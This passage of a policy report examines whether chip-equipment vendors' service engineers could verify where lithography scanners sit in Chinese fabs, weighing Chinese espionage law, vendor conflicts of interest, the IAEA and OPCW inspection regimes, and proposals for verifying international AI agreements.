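In July the bill's supporters moved to attach it, with two bills on AI chips, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, so that it would not depend on a separate vote. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's protest. On 22 July the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212. The close vote is poor evidence of opposition to chip controls, because the Democrats who opposed the bill mostly objected to the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion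 Defense Spending Bill*.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the main obstacle inside Congress in early December when he agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act had a good chance of becoming law. But both chambers still had to pass the package, and its final text was not public.

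Eastland also reported that negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so that ASML and similar companies would need US permission to service restricted equipment but would not be banned from doing so. This matches the House substitute. Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months to comply, which is close to the substitute's 240 days. The negotiators therefore seem to have followed the House on servicing, but only the published text can show whether they kept the sentence about "the same standard".

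Even a quick vote would not have changed ASML's access immediately. If the bill became law in December 2026, a 240-day deadline would fall in August 2027, and the extra 60 days in the House text would move it to October. Until then, ASML's engineers could work under Dutch rules. Chinese fabs would have months to order parts and get their technicians trained. ASML would have to weigh American penalties against China's penalties for companies that comply with foreign controls.

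If the licence requirement takes effect, access will depend on how US officials use it, because the House text leaves that open. They could approve routine repairs at fabs that make older chips and refuse all work at SMIC's most advanced sites, where a monitor would most want an engineer present. They could also approve work that keeps a scanner safe but not work that makes it more accurate.

The table covers scanners and, for comparison, American equipment. The third column assumes that the House substitute becomes law and that the Dutch and Japanese governments do not adopt matching controls.

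| Machines and fabs | Who may service them in early December 2026 | Under the House text | What public sources leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML immersion scanners at Chinese-owned advanced fabs | ASML, with Dutch licences for controlled parts, software and technology | ASML, with a US licence for all servicing | Which Dutch licences exist, and whether ASML's American staff have returned |
| ASML immersion scanners at Chinese-owned fabs making older chips | ASML, on the same terms | ASML, with a US licence | How often its engineers visit |
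| Nikon immersion scanners at Chinese-owned fabs | Nikon, with Japanese licences for controlled items | Nikon, with a US licence | Whether Nikon still sends engineers to advanced fabs |
| Dry DUV scanners at advanced fabs, or at any fab of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | ASML, Nikon or Canon; no general ban is known | The same vendors, with a US licence | Whether the vendors turn down any customers |
| Dry DUV scanners at other Chinese fabs | ASML, Nikon or Canon | Probably no change | How much work the fabs do themselves |
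| Lam, KLA and Applied Materials equipment at Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Not those companies, unless they have a US licence | No access restored | Whether Washington has granted any licences |
| Scanners at existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Their vendors | Exempt in general while the fab stays in foreign hands | What conditions apply to individual fabs |

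## Whether engineers could report, and whether they would be believed

An engineer's visit to a Chinese fab helps a monitor only if the engineer writes down what they saw, the vendor forwards the report, and a government or treaty body believes it. Chinese law makes such a report risky to write or send, and the vendor earns money from the customers it would be reporting on.

### Espionage, secrets and data

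China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The earlier law covered state secrets and intelligence. The revised one also covers other documents, data and items "related to national security interests" but doesn't define that phrase, according to *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China*, an analysis by the American law firm Faegre Drinker. *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* (2023), by the law firm Allen & Overy, warns that sending such items abroad can be illegal even if they aren't marked secret. An engineer therefore couldn't assume that an unmarked document was safe to send. Companies can be fined or lose their business licences for espionage that falls short of a crime. Individuals convicted of espionage normally get three to ten years in prison, and the maximum penalty is death.

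It is unclear how officials would apply this law to a service record. The address of a large fab is hardly a secret. But if an engineer reported that a scanner had disappeared from SMIC's most advanced site, or that the fab was splitting layers between exposures, a foreign government could use the report to decide whom to cut off. Chinese officials could easily call that a matter of national security. Confirming how a scanner is used would therefore be more dangerous for an engineer than confirming where it is, and also less reliable.

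Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. An export control agency that investigates violations might count as such a body. Service records that ASML already holds in the Netherlands may fall outside the article, but the company's Chinese staff would still need to have sent them there lawfully.

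The closest known case involves a South Korean engineer in Hefei. According to The Korea Times' *Korean man detained in China on espionage charges* (2024), he had spent nearly twenty years in South Korea's chip industry before he joined the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2016, and he later worked for two other Chinese chip companies. Chinese authorities arrested him in December 2023 on suspicion of leaking chip information to South Korea while at CXMT. A former colleague told a Korean news outlet that he had not held a post with access to core technology.

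China arrested a man who worked for Chinese chipmakers and was accused of passing on information he had learned at one. Taipei Times (2024) cited a Korean news agency's report that the alleged recipients were South Korean authorities. China confirmed the arrest but gave no details of the charge, and it is not known what information he allegedly passed on. He did not work for a foreign vendor, but a vendor engineer who reported on a Chinese fab would also be giving a foreign government information learned at a Chinese chipmaker.

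Employees of foreign companies have also gone to prison. *Lack of transparency in sentencing of Japanese 'spy'* (Kudo and Yoshinaga, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years for espionage. He had been in custody since March 2023, and the authorities did not disclose what he had done. USALI's legal news digest, *This Week in Asian Law*, counts 17 Japanese citizens detained on espionage charges since 2014. No public information connects the Astellas case with chips, but Nikon and Canon would have to consider it before asking Japanese engineers to report on Chinese customers.

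An engineer's choice of whom to report to could also be dangerous. Dong Yuyu, a Chinese journalist, was sentenced to seven years in prison for espionage in 2024. His family said the court had treated Japanese diplomats he met as agents of an "espionage organization", according to JURIST's *China court sentences journalist to seven years imprisonment for espionage* (2024). If his family is right, an engineer who took a harmless record to an embassy could get into trouble for the meeting itself.

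### The regulations of April 2026

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two sets of regulations against foreign economic pressure. One of them, Decree 834, covers supply chain security. Its Article 13 lets officials act against anyone who collects supply chain information in breach of other Chinese rules. In *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, the law firm Zhong Lun, which translated the text, reads the article as a ban on unauthorised audits. In *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), another firm, Debevoise, thinks it repeats existing prohibitions. The translated text fits Debevoise's reading better, since the article applies only where someone has broken another rule.

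Collecting information can lead to penalties. Debevoise mentions the American investigations firm Mintz Group, which Chinese authorities raided in 2023 and fined $1.5 million under the Statistics Law, reportedly over supply chain work. An engineer who reads a serial number to order a part is doing a repair, but comparing that number with a foreign government's list is closer to an investigation.

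If ASML told a government that a scanner had moved and then stopped servicing that customer, Chinese officials could treat the halt in service as an unjustified interruption of normal business under Article 15 of the decree. They could restrict ASML's trade with China and cancel its employees' right to work or live there. Customers might also sue. Zhong Lun describes a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign firm that had suspended payments because of another country's sanctions.

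Decree 835 targets foreign laws that reach into China. Article 6 lets the justice authorities identify a foreign measure as improper, after which nobody may carry it out or help to do so (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026). If they identified the MATCH Act as improper, a service record that ASML sent to Washington to obtain or keep a US licence could count as help. Debevoise explains that a foreign company could then be put on a "Malicious Entity List" and face consequences including frozen assets, fines and refused visas.

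Debevoise also notes that China has used its older countermeasures fairly rarely, so the practical risk is hard to judge. But the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order, against US sanctions, soon after the decree, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

There are two legal ways around Article 6. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure, and Debevoise thinks this includes the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. ASML's subsidiary could therefore ask to send a defined set of records, though nobody knows how readily the authorities would agree. Article 4 also allows China to settle competing claims of jurisdiction by treaty. The legal danger would thus vary greatly with the recipient:

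| Recipient | Danger in China | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's headquarters, for repairs | Probably low for ordinary service data | Sending only what the repair requires |
| Dutch or Japanese licensing officials | Espionage and data rules, whose limits are unclear | Chinese approval, and a report limited to serial number, building and date |
| US officials | The same rules, plus Decree 835 if China has identified the US measure as improper | Permission for the Chinese subsidiary |
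| A treaty body that China has joined | Low for the agreed items, but high for anything extra | A Chinese law that requires the report |

Legal pressure on a vendor would sometimes be obvious. Chinese investigations often start with an unannounced visit, when officials question employees and demand access to the company's computers, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*. A private warning to an engineer would be much harder to detect, because the engineer would keep sending reports but leave out anything awkward.

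A monitor could look for this by counting harmless mistakes. Honest records contain some, such as wrong building numbers or module swaps that nobody entered on the list. Suppose 3 percent of visits to fabs elsewhere turn up such a discrepancy. A hundred visits to Chinese fabs would then have only about a 5 percent chance of turning up none. A spotless record from several hundred visits would suggest that somebody was cleaning up the reports, or that engineers were copying the numbers from the list.

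### What the vendor owes its customers

ASML's service contracts are not public, so their exact confidentiality terms are unknown. The terms very probably cover process settings, output and production problems, the information needed to confirm how a scanner is being used. It is less clear whether they cover a scanner's serial number and address, since ASML knew both when it delivered the machine.

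Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. This exception would not help a vendor that reported voluntarily, and a Chinese customer could argue that it didn't cover disclosures required by a US government order. An engineer who reported to a government on their own would be in a weaker position than the vendor. ASML told The Economist that its former employees remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and that in some cases it has successfully taken legal action over stolen trade secrets.

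A customer might discover a breach of confidentiality when a government acted on the information. If officials refused a licence because a fab had moved three scanners, the fab could work out who had known about the move. Leaving the engineer's name out of the report would give little protection if only a few people had been in the hall.

The vendor could avoid the breach by getting the customer's consent before delivery or when a service contract comes up for renewal. To let the vendor confirm a machine's location, the customer would only have to agree to it reporting a serial number, building and date. A fab with something to hide might refuse, but many honest chipmakers would also dislike the idea. The customer's consent would not make a report legal if Chinese officials considered the information sensitive.

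### Who the engineers are

Most of ASML's service engineers in China are probably local hires, but the company doesn't publish the share. In *Dutch company eyes more opportunities in China's chip market* (Ma, 2023), ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said its staff in the country had grown from fewer than 500 in 2017 to more than 1,600 in 2023, including more than 800 customer support engineers. He also claimed "95 percent local solving power", which almost certainly means that teams in China solve 95 percent of problems without outside help, not that 95 percent of the staff are local.

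ASML recruits for this work inside China. Its undated job notice *Customer Support Engineer SZ* advertises a post in Shenzhen and says that local branches handle installation and repair in their own regions. The duties include writing work orders and field service reports, as in Austin. Yicai Global's *ASML Is Hiring in China as Dutch Chip-Making Gear Maker Expands* reports that recruits with a polytechnic diploma join the front-line maintenance team. *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026) reports that ASML planned to hire about 300 more people in China in 2026, including service and installation engineers. Most of these recruits are probably Chinese citizens, though people hired in China need not be. No comparable figures are public for Nikon or Canon.

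An engineer's nationality affects what a government can do to them, though it is no guide to their honesty. A Chinese engineer whose home and family are in Shenzhen cannot call on a foreign embassy and may have nowhere else to go. A Dutch engineer can usually leave, though the Korean and Japanese cases show that foreigners can also go to prison. Even someone who lives abroad may be unable to leave China. USALI notes that a Chinese-born employee of the American bank Wells Fargo, who was based in the United States, was blocked from leaving in 2025.

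Replacing local staff with foreigners would therefore solve little. It would be expensive, and the newcomers might understand less of what people in the fab said. Beijing could also suspect them of working for a foreign intelligence service, and US or European officials might press them to report more than an agreement allowed.

Asking less of each engineer would help more. If service forms always include the machine's serial number and building, engineers record them for an ordinary commercial reason and accuse nobody. Staff elsewhere can then compare the forms and notice that a scanner has moved. Sending different engineers to the same machine on successive visits would also make a false entry harder to maintain, since each of them would have to repeat it.

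### Former ASML employees

ASML has lost secrets through its own people. Bloomberg described the best-documented case using records from a 2018 trial, in an article republished by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer, founded XTAL near San Jose, California, in January 2014 and a sister company, Dongfang Jingyuan, in Beijing a month later. XTAL hired engineers from the ASML division that wrote software for correcting mask patterns, a step needed to print the finest circuits properly.

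One of the engineers took all two million lines of the software's source code. Another had been working for both companies at once, which ASML discovered when it examined his computer after he resigned in 2015. XTAL's lawyer admitted that the code had been stolen but said XTAL had never used it. XTAL lost the case and went bankrupt, and ASML could not collect its $845 million award. Two former employees later pleaded guilty to taking computer data. Yu had left for China before the police came to arrest him. When Bloomberg published its account, he was running Dongfang in Beijing.

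The second case is much less clear. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee had taken technical information. The South China Morning Post's *How ASML's big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts* connects the incident with China. ASML said at the time that it had informed the authorities and that the theft might have broken export rules. This is some evidence that the company will report its own possible breaches of those rules, at least when it is also the victim.

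The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which Reuters reported in December 2025, also involved former ASML engineers. The Economist adds that the team finished the prototype in early 2025 but that the machine had not yet made a working chip. China aims to reach that point in 2028, but most industry experts think a fully functional machine could be a decade away. ASML responded that it cannot control where its former employees work.

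These cases concern design secrets, and no service engineer in them is known to have falsified a record about a customer's scanner. XTAL's engineers worked in Silicon Valley, where Chinese law did not threaten them, and ASML's chief executive said they had acted to enrich themselves. An engineer acting as a monitor could likewise secretly work for someone else while still doing the official job, and ASML might find out only afterwards. An engineer of any nationality who hoped to join a Chinese chipmaker would have a motive to overlook a missing scanner.

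A false entry would be hardest to sustain where other records exist, because it would have to be consistent with parts deliveries, remote data and what a second engineer found on a visit. ASML could also check the reports of engineers who leave to work for a customer, beginning with their last year or so at the company. In the XTAL case, a check on an employee who had resigned uncovered the second job.

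### The vendor's conflict of interest

An ASML employee who reported a large customer to a government would be working against the company's interest in sales and customer satisfaction. China was ASML's largest market in 2025, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), and brought in nearly €11 billion of the €32.7 billion in total sales that ASML (2025) reported. According to IO+, up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk from the MATCH Act. ASML also surveys customer satisfaction, and its chief executive has praised the rise in the score from 86 to 88 percent.

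A report could also damage ASML directly. If a scanner were found at a forbidden site, officials would ask who had installed it there, who had supplied the parts, and whether the company had ignored earlier signs. ASML might prefer to avoid those questions even if it had done nothing wrong.

The XTAL case shows how commercial interests can shape what ASML says. In court, its lawyers called the theft "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". In April 2019, after a Dutch newspaper had linked the thefts to China, ASML publicly dismissed the idea of a government conspiracy as speculation. The lawyers may have exaggerated to win the case, or the company may have played the matter down to protect its business in China. A monitor can't tell which from the statements alone, which is a good reason to ask for dated service records instead of the company's opinion of a customer.

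ASML also has strong reasons to report honestly. A government that caught it lying could refuse it export licences. In 2022 the company advertised for a head of export control compliance in China, whose job would include balancing its duties to Chinese and foreign authorities, according to the South China Morning Post. ASML also has designs to protect. If a customer moved a scanner to a laboratory to take it apart and copy it, the company would want to know and would probably want governments to act.

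ASML has less reason to report a customer that keeps a scanner in place but uses it to make forbidden chips. Nobody is copying the machine, and it may need more service and upgrades. ASML would therefore probably help a monitor more with missing or dismantled scanners than with misused ones.

Whether penalties outweigh the vendor's conflict of interest depends on the chance that someone else discovers the violation. Suppose an honest report would cost the vendor $300 million in lost profit. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty for hiding the violation must be more than $3 billion for the expected penalty to exceed that loss. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be more than $600 million. Governments might not carry out the largest threats, since the Netherlands is unlikely to ruin ASML, Europe's most valuable company, and chipmakers everywhere depend on its machines. Independent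 spot checks backed by moderate penalties would probably influence ASML more than an enormous fine that nobody expected a government to impose.

### Clean reports and adverse ones

An adverse report about a big customer is easier to believe than a clean one because sending it goes against the vendor's commercial interests. It could still be wrong, since the engineer may have gone to the wrong hall, or the vendor may be in a dispute with the customer over money or copied parts. But a government can check a claim that a particular scanner is missing from a particular building, and the owner can disprove it by showing the machine.

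A monitor could receive a clean report from an honest vendor whose customers obey the rules, or from a vendor that has missed or hidden a violation. How much the report should reassure the monitor depends on how often a real violation would be reported. Suppose engineers notice 80 percent of missing scanners and record 80 percent of those they notice, and the vendor forwards 80 percent of those records. Only about 51 percent of violations then reach the monitor. If the monitor had put the chance of a violation at 10 percent, a clean report lowers it to about 5 percent. If each step works only half the time, the chance falls only to about 9 percent.

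So even a fairly honest reporting system leaves room for suspicion. In 2026, US officials would not take ASML's word even about EUV machines, which the company watches far more closely. A government that already distrusts the vendor will assume a lower figure for the last step. It would have more reason to change its mind if outsiders could compare a sample of the original work orders with the reports and measure how often the vendor leaves something out.

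An audit would not show what engineers had failed to write down, and the Chinese government might not trust an auditor chosen by the United States. It could suspect that a Dutch company under American pressure was inventing violations or passing on its customers' secrets. For both governments to accept the reports, each would need to see the same records and have a say in who checked them.

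## How field service differs from formal inspection

Formal inspectors have a legal right to enter a site and a duty to report what they find, under agreements between governments that distrust one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects weapons sites and commercial chemical plants. A vendor's engineer has no such right or duty, but usually visits more often than an inspector and knows far more about the machine.

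### Who can demand entry

A field service engineer enters a fab because the customer has asked for work on a scanner. The customer chooses the day and can cancel. Treaty inspectors don't need an invitation, because the country agreed to admit them when it signed.

The IAEA's model agreement, a template for countries that have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The agency gives a week's notice before a routine inspection, or 24 hours' notice at sites that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. It can also carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling.

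Routine inspections reach only places that the country has declared. Some older IAEA agreements cover only specified facilities or materials, much as a scanner agreement might cover only listed machines. To look for hidden activity, the agency relies on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives much wider access. It lets inspectors visit any "location specified by the Agency" on 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another part of it on two hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). Without a similar power, a scanner monitor could confirm that the listed machines were in place but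 could not search a nearby warehouse for an unlisted one.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member country can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, explains that the request must include the information behind the suspicion, and that countries must not make unfounded requests. The accused country must allow the inspection. Under the Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it gets at least 12 hours' notice of the site before the inspectors land.

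A treaty binds governments, so each government needs a domestic law that makes private companies admit inspectors. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain's law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. According to DESNZ (2016), the government department that applies the Act, Britain declares its relevant plant sites every year, and most declared industrial facilities in each member country are open to inspection. Inspecting commercial fabs would have a precedent in this system. A vendor's service contract could also give engineers some access, but only the vendor could enforce it, and only against its own customer.

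### How long an owner would have to hide things

In a challenge inspection, a site's owner could have five days between learning of the inspection and seeing an inspector inside. The team lands after 12 hours' notice, and the host country has up to 36 hours to bring it to the site. The two sides can then argue for up to 72 hours about the boundary of the inspected area. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

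The process is faster at most declared sites. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and can then brief it for up to three hours, so the owner has about 39 hours in all. If a scanner agreement copied these rules, a declared fab would have less than two days to prepare, while an undeclared building might have five.

Even five days would probably not be enough to hide an immersion scanner. The host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site within 12 hours of the team landing, and the inspectors watch the exits once they arrive. The owner would have about 24 hours to remove the machine before recording starts, and few owners could dismantle, crate and load a scanner that fast. However, the host keeps the traffic log until the inspectors reach the site, and could leave a truck out of it.

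A fab could hide what a scanner has been making much more easily than the scanner itself. In five days it could finish or remove its 7 nm wafers, load masks for older chips and send the other masks away. Inspectors may examine freight vehicles as they leave, but not people or private cars, and a mask fits in a bag. Challenge inspections would therefore be good at confirming where a scanner is but poor at confirming what it has been making. The same is true of field service, for different reasons, although an engineer called to a breakdown at night might see work that the fab would have cleared away before an inspection.

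### What visitors may see and record

On a routine visit, the IAEA's inspectors can enter only the "strategic points" that the agency and the country agreed on in advance. They can examine the accounting records, make their own measurements, and check that the plant's instruments work properly. If the country has agreed, they can also install cameras and seal containers so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them.

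OPCW inspectors choose what to examine within a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, they can read the records they consider relevant and interview any staff member. A government representative sits in on each interview and may object to questions. The host takes the photographs inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy. The host also takes chemical samples while the inspectors watch, and keeps a portion. Samples that leave the site go to at least two approved laboratories.

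These inspection rules let the host see nearly everything the inspectors collect, and inspectors must hand over copies. A vendor's engineer may see error data, or the inside of a machine that no inspector would think to open, and send the vendor a report that the customer never reads. A fab worried about leaks could therefore reasonably prefer the inspector.

The chemical weapons rules also protect trade secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. In a fab, the owner could switch off the screens showing process settings and still let an inspector read the serial number on a scanner. Inspectors must also obey site rules that protect "controlled environments", so a fab could require clean-room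 suits but could hardly use the clean room as a reason to keep inspectors out.

Another form of managed access limits the number of buildings that inspectors enter but lets them choose which ones. Suppose a campus has twelve buildings, one of them holds undeclared scanners, and inspectors may enter four. They have a one-in-three chance of entering the right building. If the scanners are in two buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them is 58 percent. The owner doesn't know in advance which buildings the inspectors will pick. An engineer who goes only where the customer sends them might have no chance of finding the scanners, however many times they visit.

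Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. The IAEA may not pass information from inspections to any country or company, though it can give its governing board the specific details the board needs. In a challenge inspection, the team may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. A vendor also promises confidentiality, but it can benefit commercially from what its engineers learn, because data from one customer's fab can help it improve the machines it sells to all its customers.

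### Whom visitors answer to

A field service engineer reports to a manager at the vendor, and the chipmaker pays for the work as the vendor's customer. The IAEA and the OPCW don't sell to the plants they inspect, so neither agency loses a sale by reporting a plant.

OPCW inspectors must give the host their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, and a host representative signs to acknowledge them. Within ten days the inspectors prepare a final report, to which the host can attach comments. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can have their own observations attached too. A vendor's engineer usually has no such protection against a manager who softens a report before sending it on.

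The legal protection differs even more. The host country may not arrest OPCW inspectors, who have the same personal inviolability as diplomats, or search their papers. Inspectors may send coded messages to headquarters, and their immunity for official acts continues after they leave. An engineer has only the protection of ordinary local law, and in China that law could make reporting a crime.

Governments could not easily appoint vendors' engineers as inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars inspectors from professional or commercial work for personal profit in the country they are inspecting, and servicing scanners for a salary would almost certainly count. Both agencies also forbid inspectors to operate a facility, but a service engineer can hardly avoid operating a scanner when testing it after a repair. For challenge inspections, the OPCW may not choose nationals of either the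 accusing or the accused country. Most of ASML's engineers in China are probably Chinese citizens, so this rule would exclude them from challenge inspections there.

There are good reasons for these restrictions. An inspector who repaired the machine could be blamed for damaging it, or accidentally damage evidence. An inspector who earned money locally could lose that income by filing an adverse report. The vendor's engineer has both problems, but also has the knowledge and access that come from servicing the machine.

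Under both systems, countries can reject individual inspectors in advance. But under the chemical weapons rules, once a country has been notified of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team. No similar restriction is known to stop a fab from asking its vendor for a different engineer the day before a visit.

### What happens after a refusal

Fabs have many innocent reasons to turn an engineer away, such as an urgent order to finish or a belief that their own technicians can fix the fault. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the fab is hiding something. The vendor can only ask again or threaten to withhold later service.

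Refusing an inspector is more serious than refusing a vendor's engineer because the country has already promised access. If the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that verifying a country's nuclear material requires urgent action, it can call on the country to act without delay, even during a dispute. If the agency still can't verify that the country has not diverted any material, the board can make formal reports and take other measures under the agency's statute without having to prove that a diversion took place.

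For scanners, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than how much notice the fab gets. Suppose an engineer last saw an immersion scanner nine months ago and the fab won't let anyone back in. If a monitor must prove that the scanner has moved, the fab can block that proof by continuing to refuse access. Requiring the fab to show that the scanner is still there would give it a reason to let someone in.

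The chemical weapons rules also put the host under pressure. In a challenge inspection, a country that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. In any inspection, the team can record a refused interview in its report, along with the reasons given. If doubts remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the country for clarification and then informs the Executive Council. The council's member countries still have to decide what to do, and they may not agree.

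| | Engineer's service visit | IAEA inspection | OPCW challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The customer, or the vendor with the customer's consent | The IAEA | Another member country |
| Notice to the host | As much as the customer wants | A week or 24 hours for routine visits, and sometimes none | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Places open to the visitor | The scanner and the route to it | Agreed points on routine visits; wider access under the Additional Protocol | The requested site, with limits on what the team sees inside |
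| What the visitor can record | What the repair requires and the customer allows | Measurements, samples and plant records; seals and cameras if agreed | Records, interviews, samples, and photographs taken by the host |
| Whom the visitor answers to | The vendor | The IAEA | The OPCW |
| Legal protection | Ordinary local law | Privileges and immunities set out in the agreement | Inviolability and immunity like a diplomat's |
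| After a refusal | A commercial dispute, or nothing | The Board of Governors can demand action and make formal reports | The host must offer other evidence; the Executive Council hears of unresolved doubts |

### Where the engineer has the advantage

An inspectorate can't be everywhere, and the IAEA's model agreement limits how much time its inspectors may spend at each plant. Sites with very little nuclear material get at most one routine inspection a year. For a reactor, the limit is a sixth of a person-year, or about two months of one inspector's time. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the agreement uses a formula:

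maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the larger of the plant's inventory and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium can receive up to 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year, the work of two or three people. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as many days. The limit for any plant in this group is at least one and a half person-years.

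Vendors' engineers can spend much more time at a site than inspectors can. At ASML's average staffing, a large fab might have several of them on site day and night, though a Chinese fab with only DUV machines probably has fewer. This advantage is smallest at a fab that maintains its own immersion scanners and calls the vendor twice a year, which is where it would matter most to an agreement.

Being on site often is most useful for confirming where a machine is. An inspector with a list could learn to check serial numbers in a day. Nuclear inspectors often have a harder job because they deal with powders and liquids, and the IAEA reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. A scanner is a single object with a serial number, so an inspector only has to check whether it is in the building. If a monitor had the right to enter a fab, it could therefore send inspectors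 with no lithography experience to confirm locations.

Technical knowledge matters more for judging how a machine is used. An engineer can tell a real fault from a staged one, or notice that a fab has replaced a module without the vendor's help. Both agencies' rules forbid inspectors to operate anything themselves, so an inspector who wanted to test a scanner would have to ask the fab to run it, and the fab's staff would then control the test. The IAEA's model agreement requires the host country to help inspectors obtain local services and equipment. Under a similar rule, a vendor's engineer could run the test while the inspector watched, though the inspector would still need to know enough to judge whether the engineer had run it properly.

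Inspectors can use export declarations, which engineers may lack. Countries under the Additional Protocol must declare their exports of specially designed nuclear equipment every three months, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. If governments declared scanner exports in the same way, inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with Nikon's and Canon's. An engineer from one vendor usually knows only about that vendor's machines.

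### What proposals for AI agreements ask for

Several proposals for international AI agreements include fab monitoring, but they describe it in much less detail than data-centre monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives the most detail on fabs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

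Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. Article VI has this body coordinate monitoring of any fab that makes, or could make, AI chips. Monitoring would run from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. A fab that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article leaves the monitoring methods to a still unwritten annex, so it neither gives vendors' engineers a role nor rules one out.

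The same article would control the movement of chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. Both the United States and China would have to approve any sale or transfer, even within a member country. This would make an engineer's knowledge more valuable, because if a fab asked ASML to move a scanner without approval, the request would be evidence of a violation.

The draft's commentary gives EUV scanners as an example of a key input to monitor. A real agreement would also have to cover immersion scanners, since China makes its advanced chips without EUV. The draft's definition of chipmaking equipment is broad enough to include immersion scanners.

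For data centres, the draft is more specific and calls for continuous on-site verification. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. They also cite a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let inspectors stay outside former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

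Monitoring a fab's gates would work better for scanners than for chips, because moving an immersion scanner takes freight trucks, while a box of AI processors fits in a car. A seal on the scanner's main frame, or a camera pointed at it, could also show that the machine had stayed in place between visits. These devices would monitor location continuously, whereas an engineer checks it only occasionally, and they would put nobody at risk of prison. But the fab would have to agree to them, and someone would have to check them for tampering.

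*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections among ten ways to verify an agreement. Inspectors would determine how many chips a fab was producing and whether the chips complied with the agreed rules. An inspector who could examine finished chips would have direct evidence of what the fab makes, unlike a field service engineer who sees only the scanner.

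Their proposal for whistleblowers comes closest to giving vendors' engineers a role. They list contractors among the insiders who might report a hidden facility, and a visiting engineer is in much the same position. Their precedent is a US programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Such rewards could persuade an engineer to report something big, but they could also attract false claims, and they would not produce the routine reports that confirm a scanner is where it should be.

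Wasil and colleagues also recognise that a determined government might stop insiders from contacting a monitor. They suggest regular interviews with staff instead. If a monitor spoke to every engineer on a fixed schedule, a meeting would not identify anyone as an informer. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about interviews and whistleblowers, which they think could help verify many kinds of claims, including those about chip production.

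That optimism seems too strong for vendors' engineers in China. The fraud programme works under American laws that protect people who come forward. If interviews followed the chemical weapons rules, a Chinese official would be in the room. The inspector would have immunity, but the engineer would not. Private interviews might produce more honest answers, but Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect the interviewers of recruiting spies.

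Interviewing people who no longer work in a fab might be more practical. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments look for hidden data centres by questioning technicians who know how to build them. A government could likewise ask former installation engineers which buildings they worked in. Their knowledge would be out of date, and many would still be bound by confidentiality agreements, but they might remember a site missing from the declared list.

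### Controls on computers in the Cold War

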